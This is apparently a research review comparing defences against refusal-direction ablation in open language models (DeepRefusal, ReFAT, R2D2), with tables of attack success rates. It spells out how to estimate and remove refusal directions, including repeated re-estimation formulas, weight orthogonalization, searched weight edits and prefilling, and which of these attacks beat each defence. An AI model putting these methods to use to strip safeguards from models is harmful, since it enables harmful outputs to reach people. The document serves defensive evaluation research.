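The DeepRefusal experiments ablated only activations and edited no weights. If they removed one direction at every layer and token position, as in the method the paper cites, the equivalence proof applies, and the basic weight edit along the same direction should give the same results. The proof doesn't cover weight edits found by search or attacks that remove several directions.

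Without an attack, DeepRefusal slightly lowers Llama-3-8B's scores on knowledge (MMLU, from 63.8 to 63.6) and mathematics (GSM8K, from 75.4 to 72.4). Its conversation score drops more, from 6.89 to 5.94 on MT-Bench. The control scores 6.28, so the fine-tuning data accounts for roughly two thirds of that drop and the removal for the rest.

### Whose direction the attacker removes

On Llama-2-7B, the success of ablation depends on which model the direction is estimated from. Against DeepRefusal, ablation never succeeds with the original model's direction, but it succeeds 36.9% of the time with a direction estimated on the defended model. The gap is wider for the control, even though it was never trained against ablation. Its rate rises from 16.3% with the original direction to 80.6% with a re-estimated one. Fine-tuning alone seems to have changed Llama-2 enough to make the original direction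 much less effective.

Testing only with the original direction can therefore make a defence seem responsible for protection that any fine-tuning might have given. The Mistral-7B results have this problem because Xie and colleagues report only the transferred attack for that model, using a direction taken after refusal training. The attack succeeds 0.0% of the time against DeepRefusal, but only 4.0% of the time against the control.

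Other evidence also suggests that directions carry over imperfectly between versions of a model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took a direction from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the activations of two later versions. This made a version with supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of inputs, but it had a weaker effect on the Instruct version. Removing a direction may transfer differently from adding one.

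An attacker will usually use the defended model's own direction. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the developer releases only the hardened model, so the attacker can estimate a direction only from that model. If the original weights are also public, the attacker could estimate a direction from them, but it would be easier to ablate the original model instead. A thorough test should still include both directions, because ablating the original one is sometimes more effective, as it was against representation rerouting on Llama-3-8B.

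If Yu and colleagues used only the original model's directions, which their paper leaves open, ReFAT's 10.4% on Llama-3-8B could be far too low.

### How often to remove the direction

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with six values of p and measured over-refusal on 200 benign prompts. Their judge also counted gibberish and off-topic replies as refusals. All figures are percentages.

| p | Activations affected (p²) | ASR, original direction | ASR, own direction | Over-refusal |
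|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

As p rises, the attack with the original direction r weakens steadily, while the attack with the direction recomputed from the trained model stays near full strength up to p = 0.3 and then collapses. At p = 0.3 the model has largely learned to refuse without r, but recomputing the direction gives another one that works nearly as well for the attack as r did before training. Training removes only r, so shifting the refusal signal to another direction may be enough to lower the loss.

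Brugere and colleagues make a similar objection to defences of this kind, including DeepRefusal. They argue that the robustness is tied to the particular estimate of the refusal direction used in training, and that an attacker can recover a usable direction by estimating again. The p = 0.3 result supports this, but the p = 0.5 result doesn't, at least when the attacker removes only a single new direction, and it isn't clear why. Refusal may have spread over several directions, so that removing one leaves enough of it intact, or the estimator may have picked up a difference between harmful and harmless prompts that refusal no longer depends on. In either case, an attacker who removed several directions in turn might do much better. Xie and colleagues did not try this, and they don't report how far the defended model's direction lies from the original one.

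Llama-2 at p = 0.5 looks like a milder case of Llama-3 at p = 0.3, since the old direction no longer works but the new one still does. A higher p might help Llama-2, but the sweep over p covered only Llama-3.

More removal also makes the model refuse more benign prompts. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3 points, so the rise from 23.5% to 28.5% could be chance, but the rise to 40.5% at p = 0.7 probably isn't. One plausible cause is that the finished model runs with r in place, so it has both the refusal behaviour it learned without r and whatever r still contributes. Xie and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for the undefended model, so the total increase is unknown. Their plain refusal training, without harmful openings, gave a rate of 39.5%.

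At p = 0.5, DeepRefusal has an ASR of 3.3% in the sweep but 0.2% in the main comparison, or about 16 answered requests instead of one. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that gap if the model and prompts were the same, so the figures may come from different training runs, though Xie and colleagues don't say. The gap is much smaller than the drop from 73.5%, but there seems to be only one run for each value of p, and the threshold might be different in another set of runs.

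### Other ways of constructing the direction

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B with directions found by methods other than a difference in means. One, SCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Two others follow the gradient-based work of Wollschläger and colleagues. The first searches for refusal directions perpendicular to each other, and the second for directions that also have little influence on each other's effects.

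| Direction | Undefended ASR | DeepRefusal ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SCAV | 66.9 | 1.3 |
| Orthogonal | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Independent | 46.8 | 0.0 |

DeepRefusal does very well against these attacks, so its protection on this model isn't limited to directions found with the difference-in-means estimator. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they searched for the directions on the original model or the defended one, or whether they removed several directions together in the last two methods. They ran none of these attacks on Llama-2-7B, where the defence was weakest.

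### Layerwise and recomputed directions

The experiment most relevant to ReFAT changes how DeepRefusal chooses its directions. One variant uses a separate direction for each layer. Another recomputes directions during training, which Xie and colleagues say follows Yu and colleagues. A third keeps the single fixed direction but drops the harmful openings. All figures are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. CodeAttack is a jailbreak that hides a request in a programming task.

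| Training | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, own direction | Prefilling | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal (p = 0) | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| One fixed direction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| One fixed direction, no openings | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 5.2 |
| Layerwise directions | 74.5 | 77.4 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 6.7 |
| Recomputed directions | 69.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 14.0 | 7.5 |

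Ablation had a success rate of 75.8% against the model trained with recomputed directions and 77.7% against a model trained with no removal. The standard error on each figure is about 2 points, so recomputing the directions during training gave no detectable protection against this attack. Training with layerwise directions did no better, as ablation still had a success rate of 77.4%.

This is surprising, because recomputing the direction should help. When a model is trained against one fixed direction, its refusal signal can shift to a different one, as seems to have happened at p = 0.3. Recomputing should identify the new direction each time the signal shifts.

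Xie and colleagues blame the directions computed during fine-tuning, which they report were very unstable and had trouble passing the two checks. If the trainer removes a vector that has little to do with refusal, the model isn't trained to refuse without the real refusal direction, and it may lose something else it needs. The recomputed variant's MT-Bench score of 5.09, the lowest of the group, fits this account.

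But instability is a poor explanation for the layerwise variant. Xie and colleagues say its directions differ by layer and describe recomputation only for the other variant, so the layerwise directions were presumably fixed, and ablation worked just as well. They also don't report how much the recomputed directions moved. *AnchorRep* (2026) measured the stability of a refusal direction on an unchanging Llama-3-8B. Estimates from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.995, even though each used only 15 harmful prompts. That method builds its direction partly from refusal templates, so the estimator is different, but the result suggests that small prompt samples needn't make a direction unstable and that any serious instability would have to come from the changing weights.

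The fixed direction had to pass both checks before training, whereas neither failed variant seems to have ensured that the vector removed at each layer controls refusal. Many layers, especially early ones, may have a clear difference in means that the model doesn't use to refuse. Yu and colleagues didn't check their directions this way either, but they left the first quarter of the layers unchanged.

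The test may also favour training with a fixed direction. Suppose the attack removes one direction r everywhere, and the direction s at some layer has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with r. If an activation extends 8 units along r and in no other direction, removing s still leaves 6 units along r. A model trained with s removed at that layer can keep using most of the signal along r, but loses all of it when the attack removes r. DeepRefusal trained with r removed, so its test closely matches its training. ReFAT's original test also closely matched its training, because both removed a separate direction at each layer. Each method did well against the form of ablation used in its training, which could account for much of the disagreement.

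The recomputed variant is also oddly vulnerable to prefilling, which succeeds 76.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the model that trained on harmful openings without any removal. Either this variant trained without the openings, or the removal undid their effect. If the openings were missing, the comparison changed more than the choice of direction. Their absence wouldn't explain the variant's weakness to ablation, though, since the fixed-direction model trained without them had an ASR of 0.0% under ablation. Both variants did learn something from the removal, as CodeAttack's success rate fell from 46.7% to about 7% in each.

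These variants differ from ReFAT in several ways. They appear to keep DeepRefusal's random choice of layers and tokens and, like DeepRefusal, to remove the direction on harmless requests. ReFAT also trained on more harmful examples and used LoRA matrices of rank 128 instead of 16. Xie and colleagues don't say how often they recomputed the directions or how many prompts they used. In its own paper, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 50.8% for its control to 10.4%, while the recomputed variant improved on its control by about 2 points. This large gap suggests that the variant lost something that makes ReFAT work, or that ReFAT would also do much worse under Xie and colleagues' attack. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to test ReFAT itself with directions estimated on the defended model.

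## Released Llama-3-8B checkpoints under repeated and weight-level ablation

Muhamed and colleagues attacked a ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct using directions estimated on the defended model. One round of ablation succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model. They also tried two attacks that the original ReFAT tests did not include. Repeatedly estimating and removing new directions raised the success rate to as much as 60%, and an automated search for a weight edit raised it to 85.3%.

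The paper mainly proposes a defence that plants decoy signals in a model. It compares this defence with six trained defences, including ReFAT. For Llama-3-8B, the comparison uses publicly released versions of all six.

### What each attacker can do

Every attacker in the comparison has the defended weights but not the original model, and does no further training.

In standard ablation, the attacker computes a difference in means at each of the 32 layers from last-token activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The attacker then zeroes the activations' components along all 32 directions at once while the model runs. One variant applies this to the residual stream at the start of each layer, and a second also applies it to the attention and MLP outputs. Muhamed and colleagues ran both variants on two benchmarks and averaged the four results. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they did not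 add the harmless average back after zeroing.

Re-estimation repeats this for up to eight rounds. In round t, the attacker leaves all earlier removals switched on, computes a fresh difference in means d_t at each layer, and strips out any part that lies along the directions already found there:

v_t = d_t − (d_t · r_1) r_1 − … − (d_t · r_{t−1}) r_{t−1}

Dividing v_t by its length gives the new direction r_t, and the attacker removes all t directions together. For example, suppose the first direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the new difference is (0.6, 0.8, 3). Removing the component along the first direction leaves (0, 0, 3), so the second direction is (0, 0, 1). The activation (5, 5, 2) becomes (0.8, −0.6, 2) after the first round and (0.8, −0.6, 0) after the second. All eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

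The third attacker changes the stored weights and leaves the running model alone. The searched weight edit modifies the attention and MLP output matrices:

W′ = W − α r rᵀW

With α = 1, this is the formula for weight orthogonalization. α can vary by layer, and the search chooses it along with the direction. If a component writes (1, 8, 1), which extends 7 units along r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then α = 0.5 leaves 3.5 of those units and α = 1 leaves none. The edit doesn't change the embedding table, so even with α = 1 in every layer, it isn't equivalent to zeroing the activations along r, as full orthogonalization is.

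The search tries many combinations and favours those that reduce refusals while barely changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Muhamed and colleagues report the highest attack success rate from any trial. The search takes 30 to 60 minutes and produces an ordinary set of weights that anyone can copy.

### Which judges scored which attack

For standard ablation and the searched edit, the attack success rate is the average across three classifiers. For re-estimation it comes from only one of them, LlamaGuard-2, which seems to be stricter than the average. The undefended model's first-round rate is 73% under LlamaGuard-2, while the three-classifier average for the same kind of ablation is 86 to 87%. The right baseline for ReFAT's 60% under re-estimation is therefore 73%, not 85.1%. Even that baseline is uncertain, because another test in the paper gives 80% for the undefended model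 with what looks like the same attack and classifier.

Muhamed and colleagues measured conversation quality with MT-Bench after every round of re-estimation. The first round is the same as the second variant of standard ablation, so its quality score also applies to that variant. They did not measure quality after the searched weight edit.

### The released model before any attack

The released ReFAT model differs considerably from the one Yu and colleagues described. The first two rows below show the percentage of benign XSTest prompts answered and the MT-Bench score. The remaining rows show attack success rates in percent.

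| Measure | Yu: original | Yu: ReFAT | Muhamed: original | Muhamed: ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest answered | 97.2 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 60.4 |
| MT-Bench | 7.24 | 6.98 | 7.89 | 7.37 |
| No attack | 10.4 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 27.1 | 13.3 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 | 11.5 | 55.1 | 30.0 |
| One round of ablation | 53.3 | 10.4 | 85.1 | 4.4 |

The released model fully answers only 60.4% of benign prompts that look risky. Stricter scoring may explain a little of the difference, because Muhamed and colleagues count a partial refusal as a failure. But they tested on all 250 benign XSTest prompts, and the original recipe trained on 150 XSTest prompts, so a model trained that way should score well on this test. The released model also has no protection against GCG, whereas the original paper reported that ReFAT halved GCG's success rate. The checkpoint probably came from a different training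 run or recipe, so its results may not apply exactly to the model in the ReFAT paper.

Some of the 4.4% therefore reflects general caution. A model that refuses or hedges on two fifths of harmless but risky-looking questions will also refuse many harmful ones simply because they look risky.

### Eight rounds of re-estimation

Round 0 is the model before any attack.

| Round | Undefended: ASR (%) | Undefended: MT-Bench | ReFAT: ASR (%) | ReFAT: MT-Bench |
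|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7.89 | 0 | 7.37 |
| 1 | 73 | 7.47 | 3 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 64 | 7.23 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 47 | 6.79 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 34 | 6.40 | 3 | 3.66 |
| 5 | 63 | 6.21 | 5 | 4.40 |
| 6 | 69 | 3.91 | 9 | 3.62 |
| 7 | 69 | 6.16 | 60 | 3.46 |
| 8 | 59 | 6.02 | 46 | 4.01 |

ReFAT keeps the attack's success rate below 10% for six rounds, then fails abruptly in the seventh. However, the first round already cuts the model's MT-Bench score from 7.37 to 2.46. MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so the attack leaves the model useless for nearly every purpose. The success rate is low partly because the model can no longer answer anything well.

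The 60% has the same problem, since the model scores only 3.46 on MT-Bench when the attack reaches that rate. Muhamed and colleagues define a measure that accounts for this, the highest success rate among attacks that keep quality above some floor. They don't report it for ReFAT, but it can be calculated from the table. With a floor of 6 on MT-Bench, the attacker gets 73% from the undefended model and nothing from ReFAT, because no round qualifies. Lowering the floor to 4 gives 46% against ReFAT, and lowering it to 3 gives the full 60%. The attack would fail for anyone who wants a useful uncensored model. Someone who only wants a few harmful answers might not care about the damage, though a safety classifier's verdict doesn't show that the answers were useful.

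It isn't clear why the first round does so much damage. Plain zeroing can push Llama-3-8B's activations outside their normal range, as Yu and colleagues warned, but this can't fully explain it, since the same attack lowered the undefended model's score by only 0.42 points.

Another possible cause of the lost quality is that ReFAT may have partly taught the model to refuse whenever the component is missing, so zeroing it would make the model refuse ordinary questions as well. The original ReFAT test would not have revealed this, because it restored the harmless average. Blanket refusals and gibberish both score low on MT-Bench, and Muhamed and colleagues report no separate count of refusals under attack. If this explanation is right, restoring the average might recover much of the lost quality, but they did not test this.

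The undefended columns also show that removing more from a model can weaken an attack. The success rate on the undefended model drops from 73% to 34% by the fourth round of removal. This casts doubt on Muhamed and colleagues' argument that the standard attack, which removes one direction per layer, must be at least as strong as removing a single well-chosen direction everywhere because it removes more. The 4.4% therefore doesn't show how ReFAT would fare against one direction removed everywhere, the attack that worked so well on Xie and colleagues' recomputed variant.

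### The searched weight edit

ReFAT provides almost no protection against the searched weight edit, which succeeds on 85.3% of requests against the ReFAT model and 88.7% against the undefended one. Results vary by about 3 points between repeated searches, so the 3.4-point gap could easily be chance.

There is also some evidence that the edited model still works. For each reported edit, the researchers measured how much the model's predictions on benign prompts changed, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They flagged edits with a divergence above 0.3 as degrading the model's output, and they did not flag the ReFAT edit. This is weaker evidence than an MT-Bench score would be, because KL divergence doesn't measure whether the answers are good. Still, a collapse like the one in the first round of re-estimation would probably have shown up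 in this check.

On the undefended model, ablation (85.1%) and the searched edit (88.7%) do about equally well. On ReFAT they differ by 81 points. One likely reason is that the search can reject edits that fail or disrupt the model, while standard ablation applies a fixed procedure at full strength in every layer. If full removal triggers refusals in a ReFAT model, partial removal may avoid triggering them. The search also isn't confined to the form of ablation used in ReFAT training.

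Muhamed and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities, but they suggest that training with gradients can spread refusal over many parameters and make it harder to remove by editing the weights. ReFAT also uses gradients, so gradient training alone isn't enough.

### ReFAT on five other model families

For the other model families, Muhamed and colleagues trained their own ReFAT models and tested them only with standard ablation. The quality scores below were measured before the attack, with the undefended model's score in brackets.

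| Model | ASR, no attack | ASR, ablation | MT-Bench | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.3 (27.0) | 0.0 (84.9) | 6.60 (7.92) | 90.0 (98.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 (1.3) | 7.4 (66.5) | 7.32 (8.35) | 77.6 (80.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 (8.5) | 8.4 (90.7) | 6.12 (6.78) | 97.2 (94.8) |
| GLM-4-9B | 18.2 (26.1) | 52.9 (87.0) | 2.84 (7.78) | 95.6 (96.8) |
| Mistral-7B | 41.5 (40.6) | 57.6 (86.3) | 6.58 (7.51) | 96.0 (94.0) |

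ReFAT reduces the success of ablation on all five models, but by very different amounts. It also lowers conversation quality on all five, and GLM-4-9B is close to unusable even without an attack. The table has no quality scores under attack, so even with the 0.0% on Yi, the model may have collapsed the way Llama-3 did.

The Mistral result is weak evidence against the method, because the training seems to have failed even without an attack. The trained model answers 41.5% of harmful requests when not attacked, about the same as the original. In the ReFAT paper, training brought that figure on Mistral-7B down to 5.8%. Muhamed and colleagues tried several settings for each model and kept the one that best resisted ablation. When the best still failed more than half the time, they doubled the training to 300 steps. At their listed batch size of 8, that is about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly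 10,000 in the original recipe. Longer training might have helped, although they say doubling it usually made little difference across the defences they trained.

### Why a fresh estimate finds something to remove

At a single layer, zeroing activations along the difference in means makes the harmful and harmless averages coincide, so a second estimate from the same activations would be zero. But the attacker estimates all 32 first-round directions on the intact model and then removes them together. Removing directions in the early layers changes the inputs to later layers, so the difference in means at layer 20, for example, may no longer point in the direction estimated on the intact model.

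Later layers can also build a new difference in averages from whatever information is left. In the earlier example, harmful requests have +3 or −3 along some direction and harmless ones have 0, so the averages match. If an MLP layer writes the absolute value of this component along a new direction in the residual stream, the average there is 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the next estimate can find that difference.

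For a model to begin a reply with "I" rather than "Here", its final activation must score higher against the output vector for "I" than for "Here". If this holds for every harmful prompt and the reverse holds for every harmless one, the average final-layer activations for the two sets of prompts must differ. An attacker can therefore always find another direction as long as the model opens refusals and helpful answers with different words. Removing that direction may change only the opening words, which is why Arditi and colleagues excluded the final layers.

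The seven rounds on Llama-3-8B fit Merchan and colleagues' finding that ReFAT increases the number of rounds an attacker needs, but they don't show that the released model had seven separate ways of refusing. By the seventh round, the attacker is removing 224 directions, seven in each of 32 layers. Removing the earlier ones may have mostly damaged the model.

### Several directions and concept cones

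Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of refusal directions in undefended models. They started with a set of perpendicular unit vectors b_1, …, b_N and trained them so that any mixture with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0

These mixtures form a concept cone. Adding any direction in the cone should make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating that direction should make it answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested them by ablation. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, including Llama-3-8B, although the weakest directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones.

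Removing any single direction in a cone is enough to suppress refusal, so the other directions don't act as backups, and an attacker has many directions to choose from. The geometry makes this less surprising. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a cone, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies inside it. Removing that direction from (5, 5, 2) leaves 0.8 along the first vector and −0.6 along the second. Because the second value is negative, the part that remains in the plane of the two vectors lies outside the cone. The same happens for any direction strictly inside a cone, because a vector perpendicular to it must have at least one negative weight.

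Their work on independent directions is more relevant to re-estimation. Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. When they ablated one of a perpendicular pair, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore called two directions independent only if ablating either one didn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer they checked. They trained directions to come close to this standard and found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose steadily as they removed more of these directions together, and with four removed it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction.

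Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not help. This agrees with the undefended Llama-3-8B results, where later rounds of re-estimation never beat the first. In an undefended model, one difference in means seems to capture most of what an attacker needs, even though other directions also contribute to refusal. ReFAT may make a model rely more on those other directions, which re-estimation may then find. Wollschläger and colleagues tested no defended models, so their results make this plausible but do not show that it happens.

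ReFAT's way of updating its directions might leave some of them available. Every four steps it drops the old directions and removes only the latest ones, so a model could return to a direction it used earlier in training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of training methods that suppress one direction at a time. Its alternative removes every direction found so far:

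h′ = h − Q Qᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all those directions. This forces the model to find a new way to refuse at each stage. Whether ReFAT models do fall back on old directions is a separate question, which would require tracking the directions through training.

The wording of the training refusals may matter too. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and linked easily removed refusals to training answers that all begin alike. The analysis uses stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, which is 1 when all the rows point along one line. For the matrix of first words the model is trained to produce, stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common first word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 4 if the most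 common first word starts a quarter of them. In the experiments, more varied first words went with higher stable rank in the activations and with less effective single-direction ablation. ReFAT trains a model to refuse from altered activations, but its loss does not make the refusals more varied. A ReFAT model trained on refusals with similar openings might therefore still concentrate its refusals in a few directions, though this is an extrapolation from a much smaller model with a different kind of training.

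### How refusal moved during R2D2 training

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal directions during training with R2D2, a defence that trains on a changing pool of GCG prompts. They compared one R2D2 run on Mistral-7B with an ordinary fine-tuning run. At five points in each run, they computed difference-in-means directions at many layers and token positions. They discarded any direction whose removal changed predictions on safe prompts too much, and ranked the rest by how well adding or removing them moved activations between the refusing and complying groups.

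Up to step 100 of R2D2 training, the best direction came from layer 23 or 24. By step 250 it came from layer 0, and it was still there at step 500. The differences in means remained nearly one-dimensional throughout, with an effective rank of about 1.24. Effective rank is computed from the shares q_i of the total squared length that lie along each principal direction:

effective rank = exp(−Σ q_i log q_i)

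The effective rank is about 1.22 when one direction holds 95% of the total and another holds 5%, and 2 when two directions hold equal shares. In this run, then, adversarial training moved the best direction without spreading the measured differences over more dimensions.

The best direction's move to an early layer doesn't explain R2D2's robustness. The same move had happened by step 50 in the ordinary fine-tuning run, yet GCG prompts succeeded about 58% of the time at step 500 of that run, compared with 25% for R2D2. R2D2 was most robust at steps 50 and 100, when no attack succeeded, but it also refused every XSTest prompt at those steps.

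The layer-0 direction is also probably not a refusal direction in the usual sense. When Lan and colleagues removed it at step 500, the attack success rate fell from 25% to 0.3%, and refusals on XSTest rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing a refusal direction should do the opposite. They removed it only at its own layer, so ablation throughout the network might have had a different effect. But the result shows that a direction can score well on activation measures and still be useless for suppressing refusal.

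For ReFAT, the study suggests that an attacker should search every layer again for directions, because training may have moved the useful ones. It doesn't establish that ReFAT keeps refusal low-dimensional, because R2D2 changes the prompts and never deletes a direction, while ReFAT directly trains the model to refuse by other means. The effective rank also covers only differences between averages, measured without ablation, so it would miss a second route to refusal that appears only after ablation. Repeated estimation can uncover such a route.

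## Refusal-feature adversarial training repeated on eight models

Brugere and colleagues trained ReFAT versions of eight open models and attacked them mainly by editing their weights, which Yu and colleagues had not done. On average, the ReFAT models did slightly worse than models with no defence. The results for individual models suggest that ReFAT training replaced some of their existing safety with new safety of middling strength. This helped the weakest models and hurt the strongest. An attacker who picks the best available edit does nearly as well against ReFAT models as against models with no defence.

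### How the benchmark works

The eight models come from six families and range from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Brugere and colleagues applied seven defences to them: ReFAT, representation rerouting, latent adversarial training, three other published methods, and their own defence, INSEP. They trained every defence three times on each model, with different random seeds, and used no checkpoints released by other groups.

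Four of the five attacks edit the weights:

- The standard edit is weight orthogonalization at full strength, with one direction for the whole network.
- Affine concept editing removes the same direction but adds a constant offset based on the harmless average. This supplies the bias term that plain weight orthogonalization lacks.
- The self-organising-map attack looks for clusters among the activations on harmful prompts and removes several directions derived from them.
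- The searched weight edit chooses its own layers, strength and number of directions.

The fifth attack is prefilling, which leaves the weights alone and supplies a compliant opening to the reply.

For the first three edits, the attacker tries directions from different layers and keeps the one that best suppresses refusal without greatly changing the model's predictions on benign prompts. The attacker checks for refusal using prompts from the harm test itself, which gives the attacker a small advantage against both defended and undefended models.

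Brugere and colleagues also ran these three edits three times on each trained model, drawing new prompts each time to estimate the direction. Each defence has nine results per edit on each base model, making it possible to check whether a score depends on one particular training run or estimate. The searched edit and prefilling have three results each.

A classifier scores harm from 0 to 1 on requests that appear in neither the training data nor the attacker's prompts. It is one of the three classifiers whose scores are averaged by both Yu and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues. The mean harm score isn't quite an attack success rate, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean the model answered 64% of requests. A separate language model rates coherence, directness and over-refusal. These three scores seem to describe the models before any attack, since Brugere and colleagues average them only over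 training runs and don't report them separately for each attack.

The benchmark leaves out harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model on harmful answers, because after a short run on Llama-3.2-1B the harm scores for all seven defences were within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

### The composite score

To rank the defences, Brugere and colleagues combine the measures into one number:

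composite = (1 − mean harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU ÷ undefended MMLU)

The first factor averages harm over the five attacks. The second takes the worst of the three quality measures, so good grammar can't make up for refusing everything. The third penalises lost knowledge but does not reward gains.

On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT's harm scores are 0.734 under the standard edit, 0.769 under affine editing, 0.604 under the self-organising map, 0.847 under the searched edit and 0.528 under prefilling. Their mean is 0.696. Coherence is 0.987, directness is 0.988, and the model answers 0.961 of the benign prompts, so the second factor is 0.961. The MMLU score is the same as the undefended model's. The composite is therefore

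(1 − 0.696) × 0.961 × 1 = 0.292

The undefended model had a mean harm of 0.504 and answered 94.9% of the benign prompts, so its composite was 0.470. Another defence lowered the model's mean harm to 0.063 but also lowered its composite to 0.419, because nearly half the defended model's replies were incoherent or missed the question.

The composite score weights all five attacks equally, including those that barely work. An undefended model therefore scores better if some of the attacks happen to work poorly on it, even though a real attacker would use another one.

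### ReFAT's results

The table shows harm averaged over the eight models.

| Attack | Undefended | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight edit | 0.455 | 0.643 |
| Affine concept editing | 0.462 | 0.563 |
| Self-organising map | 0.418 | 0.518 |
| Searched weight edit | 0.820 | 0.704 |
| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.503 |
| Mean | 0.499 | 0.586 |

ReFAT has the highest mean harm of the seven defences, and it lowers harm only under the searched edit. However, these are averages, and the results differ widely between models.

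| Model | Standard edit: undefended | Standard edit: ReFAT | Searched edit: undefended | Searched edit: ReFAT | Composite: undefended | Composite: ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.452 | 0.637 | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.376 | 0.436 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.320 | 0.688 | 0.806 | 0.700 | 0.512 | 0.426 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.121 | 0.570 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.720 | 0.588 | 0.893 | 0.735 | 0.251 | 0.373 |
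| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.484 | 0.527 | 0.563 | 0.835 | 0.527 | 0.379 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.097 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.647 | 0.582 | 0.928 | 0.483 | 0.339 | 0.417 |

ReFAT's composite score is lower than the undefended model's for five of the eight models. Variation between training seeds doesn't explain this, because the standard errors of ReFAT's composite scores are between 0.004 and 0.028.

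Much of the gap under the standard edit comes from Phi-4 and Gemma-2-2B. The standard edit hardly works on the undefended versions of these two models, with harm scores of 0.097 and 0.121, while the searched edit reaches about 0.84 on both. Without them, the averages under the standard edit are 0.571 undefended and 0.626 with ReFAT, which narrows the gap from 0.188 to 0.055. The two low scores may mean that the models kept refusing or that the edit damaged their answers, but Brugere and colleagues report no quality scores under attack that would show which happened.

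ReFAT's advantage under the searched edit is also less certain than it appears. The largest improvement is on Qwen3-14B, where ReFAT lowers harm from 0.928 to 0.483, but the self-organising-map attack reaches 0.818 on the same ReFAT model. The search's results can also vary considerably between runs. It scored 0.847 on undefended Qwen2.5-7B in the main comparison and 0.678 in a later test, although the other four attacks scored identically both times.

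Anyone with the weights can try several edits and keep the best, so the highest harm score for each model is more informative than the average. Across the eight models, the highest score averages 0.820 undefended and 0.756 with ReFAT. When Brugere and colleagues recompute the composite using the highest harm score instead of the mean, ReFAT gets 0.230 and the undefended models get 0.170. ReFAT then scores higher on seven of the eight models, though only by 0.002 on Qwen2.5-7B. ReFAT makes some of the weaker attacks work much better but leaves the strongest attack nearly as effective as before, so it's misleading to say simply that it makes abliteration easier.

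### What the training may have overwritten

ReFAT improves only the three models with the lowest undefended composites. The ReFAT scores span a narrower range (0.292 to 0.512) than the undefended scores (0.251 to 0.660), and the two sets have almost no correlation (about 0.08). This is the pattern to expect if fine-tuning overwrote much of each model's original safety training, but eight models provide only weak evidence.

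ReFAT also raises harm under prefilling, from 0.101 to 0.528 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.090 to 0.511 on Phi-4. Prefilling removes no direction, so these increases shouldn't be merely the result of the attacker finding a better one. Phi-4 becomes less cautious with benign prompts too, answering 95.7% of them instead of 89.7%.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have this effect. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on refusals and helpful conversations without removing any direction, the success rate of prefilling attacks rose from 30.1% to 64.5%. It fell slightly on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Brugere and colleagues didn't train a version on ReFAT's data with the removal switched off, so their results can't show whether the removal or the fine-tuning caused the damage.

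The training data are a plausible cause. Yu and colleagues used harmful requests from the representation-rerouting dataset, conversations from the large chat dataset UltraChat, and 150 XSTest prompts. The benchmark used BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, and Alpaca, a set of mostly short everyday instructions. Brugere and colleagues don't say how many examples they used for ReFAT or where the refusals came from. If the refusals were less consistent than those the models already gave, training on them could have made the models less safe.

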